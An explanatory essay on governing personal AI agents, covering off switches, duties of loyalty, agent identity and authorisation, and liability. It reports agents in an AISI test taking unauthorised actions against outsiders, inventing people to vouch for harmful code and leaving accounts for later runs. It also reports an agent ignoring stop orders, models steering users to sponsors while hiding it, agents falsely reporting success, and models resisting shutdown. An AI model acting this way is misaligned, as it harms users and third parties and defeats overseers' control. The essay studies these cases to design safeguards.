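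The most alarming example comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models. On 28 July 2026, the same month OpenAI's test agents breached the AI company Hugging Face, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test of hacking ability. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

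These were not personal agents. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible by legitimate means. AISI had also given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and had not told them to leave outsiders alone. Ordinary users could easily make this last mistake. An agent given a browser to book a table can use it to do many other things, and has a reason to try them if the restaurant is full. AISI now intends to grant internet access only where there is a specific case for it.

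No agent in these incidents got past a narrow, well-designed technical limit, such as a spending cap enforced by a bank. The incidents are evidence against relying on instructions and broad permissions, which is still a serious problem because most users will rely on them. Premise 1 is better supported for spending, which a bank can cap, than for the many things an agent might write or delete with access it legitimately has.

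### Stopping an agent

When Yue saw the emails disappearing, she ordered the agent several times from her phone to stop, but it carried on. She had to run to the computer that hosted it. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her message telling the agent that she "couldn't get you to stop until I killed all the processes on the host". Her orders, like the instruction the agent had lost, were text that a model had to interpret, while ending the program did not depend on the model.

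A reliable off switch therefore has to work outside the model, and the user has to be able to reach it in time. Closing the chat window is not enough, since OpenClaw wakes its agent every 30 minutes by default to check whether anything needs doing. It is safer to withdraw the agent's access at each account, by changing the email password or cancelling the card, because this works even if the agent is still running. A user who has connected twenty services will have to do this for each one unless her provider offers a single control for all of them.

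What an agent sets up can also remain after it stops running. During the AISI test, one agent posted public notes explaining how to reuse accounts it had set up, and agents in later runs found and used the accounts. Switching off a personal agent would not close a shop account it had opened or cancel a payment it had scheduled, which could cause similar trouble on a smaller scale.

Revoking an agent's access also cannot recall an email it has sent or, in many cases, recover money it has spent. In a sample of nearly a million actions by its customers' agents, Anthropic classed only 0.8 per cent as irreversible. At that rate, an agent taking 100 actions a day would still take about 290 irreversible ones a year. The rate for personal agents is probably higher, because almost half of the sample was software engineering, where people can usually restore an earlier version, while personal agents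 spend much of their time sending messages and buying things.

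## Whose interests the agent serves

A spending cap can stop an agent from paying too much, but it can't make the agent choose well among the options under the cap. Suppose two hotels are equally good, and an agent books the one that costs $290 a night instead of $270 because its provider earns a commission there. A three-night stay is still under the user's $1,000 cap, and she may even approve the booking, since $290 looks reasonable if she hasn't seen the other price. She loses $60 and never finds out. Premise 2, that the agent serves its user, depends on choices like this one.

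### The principal-agent problem

Anyone who hires a broker or a lawyer runs a similar risk, which economists call the principal-agent problem. The principal relies on an agent who knows more about the job, has some freedom in how to do it, and may profit from doing it in a way that doesn't suit her. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, explains that she is at a disadvantage before hiring, because candidates know their own weaknesses better than she does, and afterwards, because she often can't tell good work from bad. She also has to leave the agent some discretion, because nobody can foresee every situation and supervising each step would remove most of the benefit of delegating. These problems do harm mainly when the two want different things, as when a travel agent on commission prefers to sell the more expensive hotel.

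Agency law deals with this by giving human agents duties. Kolt takes them from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the American rules. An agent must tell the principal facts she would want to know. He must interpret her instructions reasonably, which sometimes means asking her what she meant. He also owes her a duty of loyalty, which bars him from profiting from a deal he makes for her, helping the other side, competing with her, or using her property or secrets for himself or anyone else. The travel agent can keep his commission only if he tells her about it and she agrees. Because the duty is general, she doesn't have to foresee and forbid every trick.

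### Incentives and penalties for software

Kolt doubts that the usual ways of keeping human agents loyal will work as well on AI agents. A company can give its chief executive shares, so that he gains when the owners do, but shares give software no such incentive. A developer could train an agent to seek money for itself, but that would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to control. Kolt adds that many failures of AI agents come from incompetence, which financial incentives would not fix.

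Monitoring is difficult because agents act too fast, and in too many places, for people to follow. A second AI can monitor an agent, but it may have the same flaws. Punishment is the least effective safeguard because, although a user can stop using an agent, a fine or a ruined reputation doesn't deter the software itself.

This argument is convincing about the software, but most personal agents have a firm behind them, and firms do respond to fines and bad publicity. Kolt accepts this, and the article's remedies include liability for people and companies. Incentives can therefore still work when applied to the firm, but the firm is also the party most likely to gain if the agent is disloyal.

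Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, agree that incentives designed for people work poorly on software, but they draw a more hopeful conclusion. They treat agency law as a list of harms and look for engineering that avoids them. They argue that much of it already exists in the APIs (application programming interfaces) through which programs deal with online services. An API accepts only certain requests, so if an agent attempts something outrageous, the service may have no way of doing it. For misuse, they point to training that teaches models to decline harmful requests.

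Desai and Riedl found, however, that computer scientists' theory of agents has no equivalent of a fiduciary's duties to be loyal and avoid conflicts of interest. They want developers to train models to respect these duties also. APIs can't enforce them, because a request to book the $290 hotel is as valid as a request to book the $270 one. Loyalty therefore depends on training, which the developer controls and which has to hold up against whatever instructions a provider adds later.

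### An agent with several masters

A deeper objection is that the duty of loyalty assumes one person serving another, and an AI agent has no such simple relation to anyone. A developer trains the model, a host may run it on its own computers, and the provider writes a system prompt, a standing instruction to the model that the user normally never sees. The user then types her request. All of them shape the agent's output, so it is hard to say whose agent it is. Kolt also asks who the principal is, and notes that companies that have spent heavily on agents may expect some service in return.

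The same provider can also be on both sides of a deal. If Muse negotiates the sale of a user's car and the buyer has Muse too, Meta's software is negotiating for a higher price on the seller's behalf and a lower one on the buyer's. A human agent who did this without telling them would face serious consequences.

But the law already deals with people who serve several masters. Kolt points out that most fiduciaries do, and that a trustee with several beneficiaries must treat them impartially. Personal agents could have a fairly simple order of priority, in which a provider may restrict the agent, for instance by making it refuse to lie to hotels, but may not turn it against the user. On this view, an agent's several masters are a reason to put duties on each firm involved, but they don't show that loyalty is impossible. The objection is weaker for a self-hosted agent such as OpenClaw, whose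 user can write the standing instructions herself, although she still depends on the model's developer and the sites the agent visits.

### What sways a shopping agent

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop to find out what agents respond to when nobody has told them to favour anyone. The agent saw eight products copied from Amazon, such as toothpaste or fitness watches, in two rows of four, and had to buy one for a typical person. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels across hundreds of versions of each page, so any consistent effect of a label or position had to come from the agent and not from the product.

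A product's position strongly affected whether the agents chose it. The researchers estimate that if every product were identical, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the one in the bottom right corner 4.5 per cent of the time and the one in the middle of the top row about five times as often. For that model and GPT-4.1, moving a product up a row raised its chance of being chosen as much as halving its price. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. An update to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top.

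Labels also affected the agents' choices. An agent that would otherwise choose a product 10 per cent of the time chose it between 8 and 9 per cent of the time when it had a "Sponsored" tag, and between 20 and 43 per cent when it had an "Overall Pick" badge, the shop's own endorsement. Sellers could influence the agents too, by rewriting their product descriptions. When another AI rewrote one product's description, the agents chose that product significantly more often in a quarter of the trials, once by almost 24 percentage points.

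These models are from 2025, and newer ones may shop better. None of this showed disloyalty, since the agents had no sponsor to serve and were mildly biased against advertising. But a shop that sells its top row to advertisers can also sell them influence over the agent's choice, without the provider's involvement.

### When the provider has a sponsor

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how models behave when the conflict of interest is in their own instructions. It set up 23 models as flight-booking assistants, with a system prompt that suggested but did not require favouring airlines that paid the company commission. The user asked for a recommendation between two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen of the models recommended it more than half the time. The rate was 83 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 28 per cent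 for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight 64 per cent of the time to users who seemed well off and 49 per cent of the time to users who seemed poor.

In a second experiment, the user had already chosen an airline that wasn't a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up the sponsored alternative, and when they did, they left out the sponsorship about 65 per cent of the time. They didn't lie about prices or flight times. Some did worse in a test involving a predatory lender, which GPT-5.1 recommended in 71 per cent of trials.

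*ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, objects that the models were following instructions, so the test showed only that a company can instruct a model to favour its commercial interests, not that real chatbots steer their users. That objection is fair, and it is a good reason not to accuse any particular product. The post also objects that the cheapest flight isn't always the best one, but this point is weak here because the flights differed mainly in price.

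For premise 2, though, obedience to the company is the problem. Most of these models set the user's interests aside after a mild hint placed where she couldn't see it. When Wu and colleagues told the models to consider only the customer, many improved, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90 per cent of the time.

A simple change to the user's request can prevent most sponsored recommendations. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the flight test on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two from OpenAI. When the request began by asking for a neutral comparison table, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9 to 1.0 per cent in the open models, and from 53 per cent to zero in OpenAI's. But users have to know to ask for the table, and few will do so for every purchase. Providers could build this step in, but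 those with sponsors would have little reason to.

### Amazon's own agent

The conflict is sharpest when a platform runs the agent that shops on it. In April 2025 Amazon introduced "Buy for Me", which buys from other companies' websites while the shopper stays in Amazon's app. In May 2026 it made the feature part of Alexa for Shopping, which uses a customer's shopping history, preferences and audio data to recommend and buy products.

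Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) use Amazon's shopping agent as their main example in *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief for Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). They accept that the agent gives the customer more choice, but Amazon gains by keeping her in the app, collecting data on what she buys from its competitors, and perhaps steering her towards its advertisers. Amazon doesn't tell her how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against others, or whether profit margins or advertising affect the recommendations.

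This argument rests on incentives, and the brief offers no evidence that Alexa for Shopping steers anyone. Shops have always put what they want to sell at eye level, but customers know that the shelves belong to the shopkeeper and can walk past them. Amazon arranges the page, awards the badges, sells the advertising and now also provides the assistant that reads the page for the customer. If the assistant responds to position and badges as the agents in the mock shop did, Amazon could steer customers without telling the assistant to put Amazon's interests first.

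### A legal duty of loyalty for firms

Genasci Smith and colleagues want the law to make developers and providers of agents fiduciaries of their users, at least when the stakes are high. They think the simpler remedy, disclosing conflicts of interest, has some value but is not enough, because it helps only a consumer who has the time, attention and skill to evaluate the disclosure, and an alternative if she dislikes the terms. She may never see the options her agent rejected, and the agent may even accept the terms for her.

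Good experimental evidence supports this. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to pick one from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

| How the sponsored books were promoted | Readers who chose one |
|---|---|
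| Near the top of the search results | 22.4% |
| First in the chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| By a chatbot under instructions to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% |
| By a chatbot under instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% |

Salvi and colleagues found that disclosure did little to stop the steering, as the effect of the warning and label was too small to distinguish from chance. Even the chatbot that hid its purpose was much more effective than the search page at steering people to sponsored books, and fewer than one in six of its users reported noticing any bias. The study did not find that the steering left people with books they didn't want. The sponsored books were no worse than the others, and readers whom a chatbot tried to persuade were about as likely as anyone else to keep their book when offered a dollar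 instead. Most of those who kept it still did so after learning about the experiment.

If disclosure isn't enough, Genasci Smith and colleagues argue, the law has to govern conduct. They would put the duty on firms because software is not a legal person and has no money to pay damages. Existing agency law probably won't impose such a duty on the firms, since it requires the principal to have direct control over the agent, and a user doesn't control Amazon. So Congress or a regulator would have to create it. It would contain four obligations:

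- Firms must disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, such as referral fees.
- They must not let the agent steer users towards their own or their partners' products in ways that materially harm the users' interests. Senator Warner's draft AI AGENT Act has a similar rule.
- They may use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she gives informed consent to something else. A lawyer who trades shares on a client's secrets breaches the duty of loyalty even if the client loses nothing, and the same would apply here.
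- They must get her consent before certain high-stakes actions, for example in financial services.

The second obligation provides most of the protection. The first is a form of disclosure and has the weaknesses just described, though it would at least help regulators and journalists work out where to look. The fourth depends on approval prompts, which people often accept without much thought.

The proposal is also narrow. The duty would apply only while an agent acts on authority a user has delegated, and it would start in sectors such as healthcare and finance, where firms already have similar duties. At first it would not cover two of the proposal's own examples, Alexa for Shopping and the hotel in New York. This is cautious, but it leaves out shopping, the most common use of Muse.

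### Loyalty to users and to shareholders

Lawyers had a version of this argument about online platforms before AI agents existed. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, had proposed treating companies such as Facebook as "information fiduciaries", with duties to the people whose data they hold. Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in 2019 with *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*. They argued that a company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders, and that a company that makes its money by holding people's attention and selling it to advertisers can't also put those people first. A fiduciary with such divided loyalties, they wrote in a line Kolt quotes, "teeters on the edge of contradiction". They also feared that a vague duty would make the platforms look respectable and distract lawmakers from breaking them up or changing how they make money.

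Genasci Smith and colleagues answer that hospitals and financial firms balance duties to patients and clients with duties to shareholders. Directors also have to obey the law even when it costs the company money, so a clear statute would settle most direct conflicts between these duties.

A duty of loyalty also makes more sense for an agent than for a social network. Users don't give Facebook's news feed a task, so it is hard to say when Facebook has been disloyal to them. A user who asks an agent for a good hotel has set a task, and someone can compare the room she got with the others listed. The objection about business models is harder to answer. A provider funded by subscriptions could accept the duty without much difficulty, but Meta intends to charge businesses when Muse helps them complete a sale, and would be tempted to interpret "materially harm" as far in its own favor as it could.

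### A bad guess or self-dealing

Even a clear duty is useless if nobody can tell when a firm has broken it. An agent that books the more expensive hotel may have been serving its provider, or it may have guessed that the user would prefer it. A human travel agent can at least be questioned under oath. Agents in the mock shop also made plenty of innocent mistakes. For example, when the price gap was small, GPT-4.1 failed to pick the cheapest of several otherwise identical products about 9 per cent of the time.

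Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, gives an example of how little the record of a conversation may reveal. A shop has two pairs of headphones with equal battery life. One pair is more comfortable and the other is better in a further respect. The agent asks whether comfort or battery life matters more, the user truthfully answers "comfort", and the agent recommends the comfortable pair. A user who cares most about comfort and one who cares most about the feature the agent never mentioned would have the same conversation, word for word, but the recommendation is right only for the first.

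Li then tested whether a sponsor could exploit this. One model chose the question, and a separate one, which was given no information about any sponsor, made the recommendation to a simulated user. When Li told the first model only that the platform would benefit from one product, the choices didn't change. When Li told it to ask about the sponsor's strong point and leave out the rival's, recommendations of the sponsored product rose from 40 to 70 per cent. Twelve of the 40 simulated users ended up worse off and none ended up better off. An AI judge rated every targeted recommendation it checked as consistent with the conversation, but flagged the questions as one-sided.

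Li used invented preferences and an explicit harmful instruction, so the test shows only what is possible. The gentler hint had no effect, which is mildly encouraging because a gentle hint worked well in the flight test. But Li used a newer model and a different task, and either could explain the difference.

A single booking will rarely show whether an agent favors its provider over its user, but many bookings might. Suppose a hotel chain pays the provider commission, and an honest agent would choose that chain half the time. A user who sees it chosen for six of her ten trips has no grounds for complaint, since an honest agent would choose it at least that often 38 per cent of the time. If the agent chooses it for 600 of 1,000 similar trips, luck is no longer a believable explanation.

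The weak point is the assumption that an honest agent would choose the chain half the time. The chain may have better hotels, in which case an honest agent would choose it more often. An auditor can avoid this assumption by repeating the same requests while randomly changing which hotel pays the commission. If the agent's choices change with the commission, its guesses about the user's taste can't be the cause. Wu and colleagues also assigned their sponsors at random. The test has to cover the whole system, including the questions the agent asks, because Li's recommender would have passed if it had been inspected alone.

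Only the provider, or a regulator with access to its systems, can run such a test properly. A user can't see who pays commission, and a loss of $60 isn't worth a lawsuit. Kolt mentions a way to shift some of the burden, which is to presume the agent disloyal unless it can explain how its action served the user. That would work reasonably well for the hotel, because the provider could produce a list of the rooms the agent rejected and their prices. It would be much harder to apply to a request for a nice present for the user's sister.

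## Identifying an agent and recording what it did

A regulator who suspects that a commission influenced a booking, or a hotel with an unpaid bill, must first establish which agent made the booking and for whom. Premise 3 holds that someone can trace each act to a party who bears its cost, but this is often difficult because many agents log in as their users.

### An agent with its user's password

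Suppose the woman who wants a room in New York has an account with a hotel chain and gives her agent the password. The agent logs in and books a room. The hotel's records would look the same if she had booked it herself, or if a thief had booked it with a stolen password.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, list three things a counterparty should be able to verify: that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person has permitted the action. When an agent logs in to a hotel account with the customer's password, the hotel learns only the name of the account. The hotel can't report a faulty agent to its provider, because it doesn't know who the provider is, and it can't block the agent without locking out the customer.

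In August 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned in *Back to the Future* that sharing passwords with agents undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove later that a particular person agreed to a transaction. A user who regrets spending $810 on a hotel can blame her agent, and the hotel can't prove that she agreed to the booking. But if the agent really did misread her request, she can't prove that either, because the record shows that she made the booking.

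OAuth is a standard that lets people give one service limited access to their account on another without sharing a password, as when a scheduling app reads someone's calendar. The app receives a token, a string of characters that works like a hotel key card. But OAuth's designers had human users in mind. According to *AI Identity* (2026), developers who apply OAuth 2.0 to agents unchanged either let the agent reuse the person's own token, which is impersonation again, or give it a permanent key with far too much access.

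### A grant that the hotel can check

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends replacing impersonation with explicit delegation, in which the token names both the user and the agent. South and colleagues would add this to OAuth and a related login standard. Their scheme depends on digital signatures. The signer uses a secret key to produce a code that nobody else could produce, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If the agent booked directly with a hotel that supported all this, the booking would work roughly as follows.

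1. The user logs in to an identity service, perhaps the one behind her email account, and signs a grant. It names her, her agent and the provider, and permits the agent to reserve one room in New York for three nights, for at most $1,000, before midnight.
2. The agent sends this grant and its own credential to an authorisation server, which issues a token for the hotel. The token has one field for the user and another for the agent.
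3. The agent presents the token with its request for a room at $270 a night. The hotel's software checks the signature, the expiry time and whether the user has revoked the grant, then compares the request with the scope. The room is within the limit, but a suite at $2,000 a night would not be.
4. The hotel logs the booking with the time, the price, the user, the agent and the provider. The provider keeps its own log.
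5. The grant expires at midnight. If the user revokes it sooner, the hotel refuses the agent's next request, though a booking already made stands until somebody cancels it.

Both the hotel and the bank now enforce the spending limit. South and colleagues point out that a user can instruct her agent, or a provider can block certain websites, but the service the agent connects to usually gets no information about what the agent may do. They imagine a doctor's agent that logs in to a patient portal with ordinary credentials. The agent can't process video, so it bases its diagnosis on the written notes alone, and the doctor overlooks the standard caveat. If the credential had listed the agent's limitations, the portal could have asked a human to review the video.

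Theft is still a risk, since anyone who copies an ordinary token can use it. NIST recommends narrowly scoped, short-lived tokens and a further check that the agent holds a secret key matched to the token. A valid grant also doesn't prove that the user wanted this hotel. If the agent books a bad room for $900 because of a dishonest review, every check still succeeds. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a partial remedy called SUDP, which ties the user's approval to a standardised description of the operation, so that an agent can't easily use consent for one purchase to make another.

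Revoking permission becomes complicated when people share an agent. If a couple both authorise an agent to use the family's travel account and the husband later withdraws his permission, the agent should presumably still work for his wife. VERA, another system in the same survey, revokes one link at a time and preserves access as long as an independent chain of authorisation remains.

### What existing systems check

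Few counterparties can do all of this yet. When South and colleagues examined MCP, the common format for connecting agents to tools, in January 2025, its access controls were optional. MCP has since gained an authorisation specification based on OAuth 2.1, but the versions published in 2025 still let developers leave it out.

Agents that browse ordinary websites can sign their requests. Under a scheme called Web Bot Auth, which OpenAI and the internet company Cloudflare began using in 2025, a provider publishes a public key that websites use to check the signature on each request. A website can then tell which provider's agent sent a request, but the signature doesn't show which user sent the agent or what the user allowed it to do.

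Payment firms have gone further, probably because somebody has to cover the loss from every disputed charge. In October 2025 Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol, which Forkast's *What is agent identity* describes as a cryptographic framework for verifying agents that make payments. Google had announced its Agent Payments Protocol a month earlier, with partners including Mastercard and PayPal. It records what the user authorised in signed "mandates". If the user is present, she signs the final basket and price. Otherwise the agent relies on a mandate she signed earlier, which describes what it may buy and within what limits. This is close to the hotel grant but covers only payments, so an agent doesn't need a mandate to send an email or cancel a stranger's place in a gym class.

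NIST's own programme has moved slowly. Early in February 2026 it published a concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, on how organisations should identify agents and manage their keys. The paper drew more than 600 responses. On 17 February NIST launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which might become the most consequential federal initiative yet for autonomous AI, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). Since then NIST (2026) has finalised general guidelines on protecting access tokens, and its staff have published two blog posts on agents, *Back to the Future* and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). But the project to demonstrate how all this would work was still "planned" in November, according to the notice for a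 conference talk by Galluzzo (2026), *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

That project may not help much with personal agents. It concerns agents inside companies, and *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, notes that the project does not aim to cover outside agents from untrusted sources. For a hotel, a guest's agent falls into this category. NIST accepts that consumer agents are the harder problem, because a business has little control over how they identify themselves and may not be able to distinguish them from people. The FIDO standards group is in the early stages of developing credentials that bind an agent to its user. Giving an agent a password takes a few seconds, and NIST expects people to keep doing it until the secure method is as easy.

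### Licence plates for agents

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares agent safety to road safety. Training makes individual drivers safer, but roads also need traffic lights and licence plates. The paper defines "agent infrastructure" as shared systems outside the agent that affect how it deals with others. Some of the proposed systems would help after something went wrong. For example, rollbacks would undo an agent's actions, and a separate channel for agent traffic could be closed in an emergency while people went on using the website.

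One proposal for tracing agents combines identity binding, certification and agent IDs. Identity binding links an agent to a person or company, much as a vehicle registry links a plate to a driver. Certification lets somebody vouch for a claim about the agent, such as which tools it can use or whether it deletes private data afterwards. An agent ID uniquely identifies one instance, meaning a running agent with its own user, memory and tools. The certificates and bound identity can be attached to this ID.

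An ID could link an agent's actions across services, which an OAuth token can't do because it belongs to one service. Investigators could use an ID to find that the agent that harmed a gym's customers in the morning also made ten hotel bookings in the afternoon. However, Chan and colleagues acknowledge that IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them. No credential would have made a difference on the Australian gym's website, because it never checked who was cancelling a reservation.

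### Which person, and which agent

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) tells a story set in 2030 in which a man lets his agent fix his slow internet. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI comes to his door because his home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can find the one that approved the connection.

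Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which connects an act to the human or company behind it, from "thick" identity, which picks out the agent itself as a lasting unit with stable, coherent goals. They think the law will need thick identity because even careful users can't foresee everything their agents do, so courts will sometimes have to penalise the agent, for example by taking its assets. A penalty works only if it affects whatever made the decision, just as a child has no reason to stop misbehaving if her twin sister always gets the blame.

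Thin identity still works fairly well when an agent is copied. If the user copies her OpenClaw installation to a second computer, both copies act for her, and a log will lead to her even if they share a credential and nobody can tell which of them acted. It is much less clear whether she has one agent or two, because the copies begin with the same instructions and memories and then accumulate different ones. Arbel and colleagues also cite tests by Palisade Research in which some models resisted shutdown more when told that no other copy of them existed, which suggests that those models do not treat the loss of one copy as the end of the agent.

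An update creates the opposite problem by changing an agent's behaviour under the same name, as happened with Gemini 2.5 Flash in the mock shop. Thin identity would still connect a purchase to the user and the provider, but a certificate issued before the update might no longer describe how the agent shops. The log should therefore include the model's version.

Thin identity is most fragile when an agent divides its work. For example, an agent booking a hotel might assign the search to one sub-agent, the reviews to another and the payment to a third. Each sub-agent needs narrower permissions than its parent, so that only the third can spend money. Each also needs a record of which agent created it. Without that record, the hotel can trace the booking only to software that stopped running an hour later. In terms of thick identity, three sub-agents with a common task could reasonably count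 as one agent or as three.

Arbel and colleagues propose solving both problems with an "A-corp", a company that AIs run and identifiable humans own. An act would count as the company's only if it carried the company's digital certificate, so every act of the company could be traced to an owner. Competition would produce stable goals. The AIs in charge of an A-corp would share control only with AIs that had the same goals, because otherwise they could lose the company's money and computing power, and badly organised A-corps would go broke.

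The first half of this is straightforward, but the second is a prediction about software that is far more independent than today's shopping agents. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) consider the evidence on AI behaviour insufficient and cite work that disputes whether language models have stable preferences. A hotel mostly needs thin identity, because it wants somebody to pay the bill. Knowing which instance made a mistake helps the provider fix it, and a serial number and a version number are usually enough for that, without any theory of the agent's goals.

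### Privacy and the power to issue credentials

People have good reasons for not wanting every act traced to them. Someone might use an agent to ask a clinic about an embarrassing illness or to contact a journalist about an employer. Chan and colleagues list threats to whistleblowers, personal safety and the expression of new ideas, and conclude that identity binding won't suit every use of agents. They add that a bound identity needn't be public. A trusted intermediary could hold the user's name and release it only for a legal reason, as internet providers do in criminal investigations, or could confirm only that a real person was responsible. That would answer much of the objection for a single booking, but less of it for an ID that follows an agent across many services, because whatever lets an investigator connect a person's activities would also let an advertiser or a hacker do so.

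*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a way to trace agents without requiring them to carry identification. An investigator puts distinctive text, called a canary, where the misbehaving agent will read it, and the vendor searches its records for the conversation that contains it. Simple canaries worked almost perfectly when nobody was trying to evade detection. Because some users filter what their agents read, the researchers also built canaries into the meaning of the text, so that removing them made the agent worse at its task. The method works only if the vendor cooperates and the agent is still active when the investigator plants the canary.

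Whoever issues credentials or certificates gains power over who can take part. An issuer might refuse a rival's agents, or approve anyone who paid. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that often certified websites' privacy policies without checking them. One study found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it, presumably because the worst sites had the most to gain from a seal. A public registry, such as the one suggested in Senator Warner's draft AI AGENT Act, would replace a commercial gatekeeper with a political one. Competition among issuers would make exclusion less likely, but could make certification laxer if agents' owners chose whichever issuer checked least.

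Self-hosted agents are the biggest gap. Nobody can make an OpenClaw user attach an identifier to her agent, and an agent that runs in her browser under her own account may look just like her. Websites can check for inhuman speed or set puzzles, but Chan and colleagues report that such puzzles tend to be unreliable. A site could refuse any agent without credentials, but this would give the agent's owner another reason to pass it off as a person. Canaries might help if the agent uses a model on a developer's servers, since the developer could search for them, but not if the model runs on the user's own machine. Banks will still know whose card paid. For messages, posts and cancelled reservations, the only thing to trace may be an account, and in AISI's tests agents opened accounts and invented people to go with them.

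### What a log leaves out

Even when an agent is perfectly identified, its log mainly records what it did. The log for the New York booking might show a search, forty results, a request for a room at $290 and a payment, but not why the agent chose that room. Asking the agent is unreliable, because a model can write a plausible explanation whatever the cause. Agents also sometimes report success when they have failed, as some did in Shapira and colleagues' test, so the software that carries out the actions, not the model, should write the log.

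A fuller log would include everything the model received, such as the text of the hotel pages and the provider's standing instructions. It would expose any hidden instruction to favour a sponsor, and many prompt injections. But it would also contain the user's calendar and private letters, so keeping it for years would create a new risk for her. The provider would normally hold the log, and if it had written the sponsor instruction itself, it would have little reason to volunteer the log.

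## Who answers for an agent's mistakes

Premise 3 also requires someone to bear the cost of an agent's mistake. A complete log from the provider can show that the user's agent made the mistake, but not who should pay for it. The New York booking could go wrong in at least three ways. The agent might misread "good" and book a non-refundable room at $640 a night. It might book a room at $340 despite the user's $300 limit. Or hidden text in a listing might lead it to send $810 to a fraudster for a room that doesn't exist.

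The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine uses the same request for a good hotel in New York to show which questions Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act does not resolve. The bill, which Warner formally introduced on 21 July 2026, would put duties on providers. But it does not divide the loss among users, sellers, platforms and providers when an agent acts without authority, and it does not specify when an agent can bind its user to a contract. Unless Congress resolves these questions, courts will have to apply older rules, most of which assume that a person made the decision.

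### The contract with the hotel

American law has recognised contracts made by software for a quarter of a century. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a model law from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted. Under section 14, "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no human reviewed what they did or the terms they accepted. E-SIGN, a federal law passed in 2000, applies in New York too. It stops a court from rejecting a contract merely because an electronic agent made it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

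The user probably has to pay for the $640 room, because she asked for a good hotel and the agent booked one. The $340 room is a harder case, because it exceeded her $300 limit. If a human assistant had gone over the limit, the hotel could usually still hold her to the booking, provided the assistant reasonably appeared to have her authority. A hotel that receives only her name and card number can't know about the limit. But if the agent had presented a signed grant of the kind South and colleagues propose, the hotel would have seen the limit and could hardly claim to have been misled.

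Section 10 of UETA also lets someone who makes an error while dealing with another party's software cancel the transaction, if the software gave her no chance to correct the error and she acts promptly. That would help a traveller who types 11 nights instead of one on a hotel's website. UETA has no similar provision for a traveller whose own agent makes the error.

Older contract law sometimes releases a party from a contract it made by mistake if the other side knew about the mistake. In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal considered how this rule applies when programs trade with each other. Software had traded cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange, Quoine, had reversed the trades. The majority examined what the programmer on the winning side had known, found no intention to exploit a mistake, and held that Quoine had broken its contract. This approach suits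 a program whose author fixed the rules in advance, but it is much less useful for a language model, whose developer did not have the particular transaction in mind.

### Claims against the provider

A user who has to pay the hotel may try to recover the money from her agent's provider. Few courts have ruled on AI agents, and the best-known decision concerns a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this, found the airline negligent, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and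 fees.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the case was fairly easy because the company's chatbot gave wrong information on the company's own website. With a personal agent, the reasoning could help either side. A user could argue that Muse is part of Meta's service, just as the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website. But a hotel could argue that the agent belongs to the user, so she must answer for whatever it tells the hotel.

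To win a negligence claim, she would have to show that the provider failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her loss. American courts often reject such claims when the loss is purely financial and the two sides have a contract. Here the contract is the provider's terms of service, and such terms commonly limit the provider's liability.

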